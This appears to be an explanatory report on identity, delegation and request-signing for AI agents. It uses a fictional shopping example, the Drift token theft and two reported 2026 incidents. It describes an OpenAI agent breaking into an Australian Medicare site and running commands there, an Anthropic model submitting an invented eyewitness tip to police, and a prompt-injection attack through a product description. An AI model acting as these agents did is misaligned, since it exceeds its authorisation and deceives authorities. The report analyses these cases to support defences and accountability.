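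*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project. The draft covers how organisations should identify and control AI agents that can enter their systems and act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the draft, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that it drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and is still taking comments, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

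The paper concentrates on agents inside businesses and on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, the usual way to let one program use an account on another service without the password. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, covered similar ground in its October 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It found that current standards work reasonably well within one organisation but less well when agents work across organisations or pass tasks to other agents. It also objected to agents logging in as their users, because the records then don't show whether the person or the agent took an action.

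### One order at a shop

Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle for at most £40. A fictional company, Cartwell, operates the agent, which runs on a model from Northlab, the fictional developer from earlier sections. The shop has its own agent that answers questions about stock.

Cartwell's agent first looks up the shop's agent using A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. The shop publishes an agent card, a short file listing the agent's name, web address, skills and login requirements. The shop can sign the card, although A2A doesn't require this. A valid signature shows that someone signed the card with the shop's key and that nobody has altered it since, but the agent may still be worse at its job than the card claims.

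Next, Ana logs in at the shop and approves the purchase. The shop's login service signs a delegation token with these contents:

- **User:** Ana's account
- **Actor:** Cartwell's shopping agent
- **Recipient:** the shop
- **Permission:** one order of up to £40
- **Expiry:** ten minutes from now

The separate fields for user and actor come from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard. If Cartwell's agent passed the job to a second agent, a new token could name both agents. The standard requires the shop to base its decision on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors only as information. The token's record of actors leaves a trail for tracing a harmful act back through several agents to the person who authorised it, a problem shiwani42 raises in *Who Is That Agent?*

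Finally, the agent places the order, and Cartwell signs the web request:

s = Sign(Cartwell's signing key, shop's address ‖ token ‖ H(order) ‖ time ‖ expiry)

This step uses Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), defines a header that gives the shop the location of the operator's public keys. The shop downloads the keys from a fixed address on Cartwell's website and checks the signature.

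| Signature | Made by | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the agent card | The shop | The shop published this description | Whether its agent behaves as described |
| On the delegation token | The shop's login service | Someone logged in as Ana gave Cartwell's agent this permission | Whether Ana wants this particular kettle |
| On the request | Cartwell | A holder of Cartwell's key signed this order for this shop | Which model chose the kettle, and why |

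None of the three signatures covers Northlab's part. Cartwell could name the model in a card of its own, but it could then switch to a cheaper model without updating the card. A trusted execution environment could report a hash of the program and perhaps of the weights. The instructions are harder to cover because they change with every task and include Ana's private request.

The protection a signature gives also depends on which parts of the request Cartwell signs. If Cartwell signed only the shop's address and the time, someone who got hold of the request could attach the same signature to a different order until the signature expired. The shop trusts Cartwell's public key because it came from Cartwell's website, so the scheme is also vulnerable to weaknesses in website certificates and to lookalike addresses.

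Replacing a stolen key is fairly simple because Cartwell only has to remove the old public key from its website and publish a new one. A shop that updates its saved copy of the key list once a day would keep accepting the stolen key for up to a day. As with attestations, nobody has to choose an effective revocation date.

### The Drift token theft, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent from the US company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, and Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection. Anyone who held a token could use it.

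From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce. Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys that could get them into other systems. Salesloft later traced the theft to its GitHub account, which the intruders had entered between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens there.

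The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that each customer had approved. According to Salesforce, unusual activity in Drift's connections exposed the intruders. They had deleted some of their query jobs, but the underlying logs remained, so customers could still look for signs of the export.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. This ended the thieves' access through Drift to every customer's Salesforce data at once, because Salesforce both issued the tokens and checked them, an advantage Microsoft also had in the Storm-0558 case. Cutting off access to other services took longer. On 28 August Google warned that the thieves had also taken tokens for other products connected to Drift, and had used some on 9 August to read email in a very small number of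 Google Workspace accounts.

Revocation could not recover the exported data, and every password or key in it had to be replaced separately. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. The login company Okta kept the intruders out by accepting connections to its Salesforce data only from approved internet addresses.

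### Short-lived and long-lived tokens

OAuth commonly uses two tokens. An access token gives access to the data and may expire within an hour. A refresh token gets new access tokens without making the user log in again, and it may work for months or until somebody revokes it. A thief who copies only the access token has at most an hour of access, but one who also copies the refresh token can keep renewing that access.

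| What the thief copies | How long it works |
|---|---|
| An access token that lasts one hour | Up to one hour |
| A refresh token with no expiry date | Until somebody revokes it |
| A token bound to a key in a hardware security module | Only while the thief can also use the module |

The last row describes a token that contains a hash of the agent's public key. The agent must sign each request with the matching secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. If Drift had stored such keys as files beside the tokens, the thieves could have taken both.

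Another defence is to make each refresh token work only once. If a thief uses an agent's token first and receives a new one, the real agent will still present the old token at its next routine renewal. The login service can then detect the reuse and cancel the whole series of tokens. This depends on the real agent still running.

Short-lived tokens make agents more dependent on the login service. If every agent needs a new token each hour, an outage at that service stops all of them within an hour. That is tolerable for a shopping agent, but a hospital might reasonably want tokens that last longer or a second login service.

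*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes related changes to Anthropic's own systems. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It also advises outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the environment where an agent runs, so that an agent that exceeds its task, or an intruder who takes it over, has no key to copy.

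### A valid agent that reads the wrong text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of the web pages it reads as one long input. Training teaches it to treat the two differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. An attacker can therefore put text on a page that the model mistakes for an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection.

In the kettle example, a dishonest seller might plant text in a product description that leads Cartwell's agent to choose an inferior kettle for £39. Cartwell's signature on the order would be genuine, the token would be valid, and the price would be within Ana's limit, so the shop could check every signature correctly and still send her the wrong kettle. Similarly, if an intruder gets an HSM to sign malware, the signature will be valid.

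Ana's £40 limit at least keeps the damage small. If the token had allowed unlimited orders or access to her saved addresses, the planted text could have done much more harm. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes splitting a software-writing agent into an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner, with temporary permissions and a human consent step. This is sensible because the part that reads outside text would no longer hold all the powers. But people who get twenty approval requests a day soon stop reading them, a danger the OpenID Foundation's paper also discusses.

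An agent can also do harm under its operator's name even if no one has tricked it, as happened in two incidents in the summer of 2026.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public files.

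OpenAI notified the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had also read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI was the first to notice the breach, while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

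If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, staff could have identified the company from the website's own records from the first morning. The signature alone would not have raised an alarm, since staff at a public statistics site have little reason to suspect a request from OpenAI. It would have helped more after the email arrived, because staff could have searched their records for it and listed what the agent had requested. Other agencies could have done the same. Instead they depended on OpenAI's review, which was still finding Australian cases in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth government site.

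Logged signatures might also have narrowed a dispute about what the agent did. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might not have needed a workaround. OpenAI described the agent running instructions and creating a file, which suggests that it did more than follow a link. But neither side had released the activity logs when Martin wrote. Signatures could have established which requests came from OpenAI, though not whether they amounted to a hack.

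A delegation token would have made no difference. The agent used a flaw that worked without an account, so there were no permissions for the site to check.

### The police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). One page described the murder and had a form for people with information. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form with a made-up eyewitness account.

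The email announcing the tip went to a spam folder. Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such cases under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted.

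| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found it | By 12 August, within 54 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
| Company notified the authority | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| How it came to light | OpenAI reviewed its own records | Anthropic found it in its own records |

An agent identity might have helped more here than in Australia. Police have no use for witness accounts written by an AI company's test agent, so their website could have rejected any submission with such an agent's signature, if it had software to check for one. A label saying "sent by an AI agent" would have achieved less, since it would have gone to the spam folder with the rest of the email.

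### Searching the company's logs or the website's

In both cases, the act could be traced to the agent only through the company's own records, which are enormous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search by Anthropic, for more serious intrusions. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe. Anthropic published that result nineteen days before it discovered the police tip, which was much less serious and not what the search was for.

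In October, Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with the country's government systems, Bot Mutiny reports. The committee had to take this on trust because outsiders can't repeat such a review. If requests had been signed, each agency could have searched its own logs for Anthropic's key. That would have been a much smaller job than reviewing the transcripts, but it would have found only requests that Anthropic had signed.

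The operator has to sign requests at a point the agent can't avoid, such as a gateway that handles all its outgoing traffic. If the agent holds the key, or can open another connection, the requests that matter most may go out unsigned. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, which would make such a gateway easier to enforce.

Australia plans a different remedy, which is to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. A reporting duty could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would have had less effect on the eight weeks before that, when nobody at OpenAI seems to have known there was anything to report.

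### Privacy, small developers and unsigned agents

Web Bot Auth names only an agent's operator, in this case Cartwell, which may have a million customers. This limits the tracking that critics of agent identification worry about. If a token instead named Ana at every website her agent visited, the sites could combine their records of her. A site that serves public pages doesn't need to identify the customer who sent the agent. If a site requires an account, the login service can give it a pseudonym that no other site receives. The OpenID Foundation's login standard already includes this option.

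This answer is weaker for people who run an agent on their own computers under their own web address, because identifying the operator then identifies the user. It also doesn't suit services that depend on anonymity. For example, a frightened witness might use an agent to translate a tip for the police, and a rule that every agent must identify its user could deter the witness from sending it.

Small developers complain that websites may admit only operators on an approved list, which large companies can join easily but a student's project may be unable to. Web Bot Auth itself is easy for them to adopt, since they need only a key and a website on which to publish it. The draft's two authors work for Cloudflare, which controls access to many websites, and Google, which operates agents. astral100 (2026), in a comment submitted to NIST, recommends adding decentralised identifiers, which a developer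 can create without permission from a central body. These would give a newcomer a name that others can verify, but no reputation. Websites could let unknown signed agents read public pages at a modest rate and require more evidence before accepting orders.

The hardest objection is that malicious operators won't sign their agents' requests. Signatures cannot expose these agents, because their operators can make the requests look like those of a person using an ordinary browser. A website that treats every unsigned visitor harshly will mostly inconvenience people. Signatures are more useful for dealing with accidents at companies with reputations to protect, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, than for preventing crime. A thief using such a company's key would also look more trustworthy than an unsigned visitor, so a website that gives signed agents extra privileges should limit what each agent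 can do.
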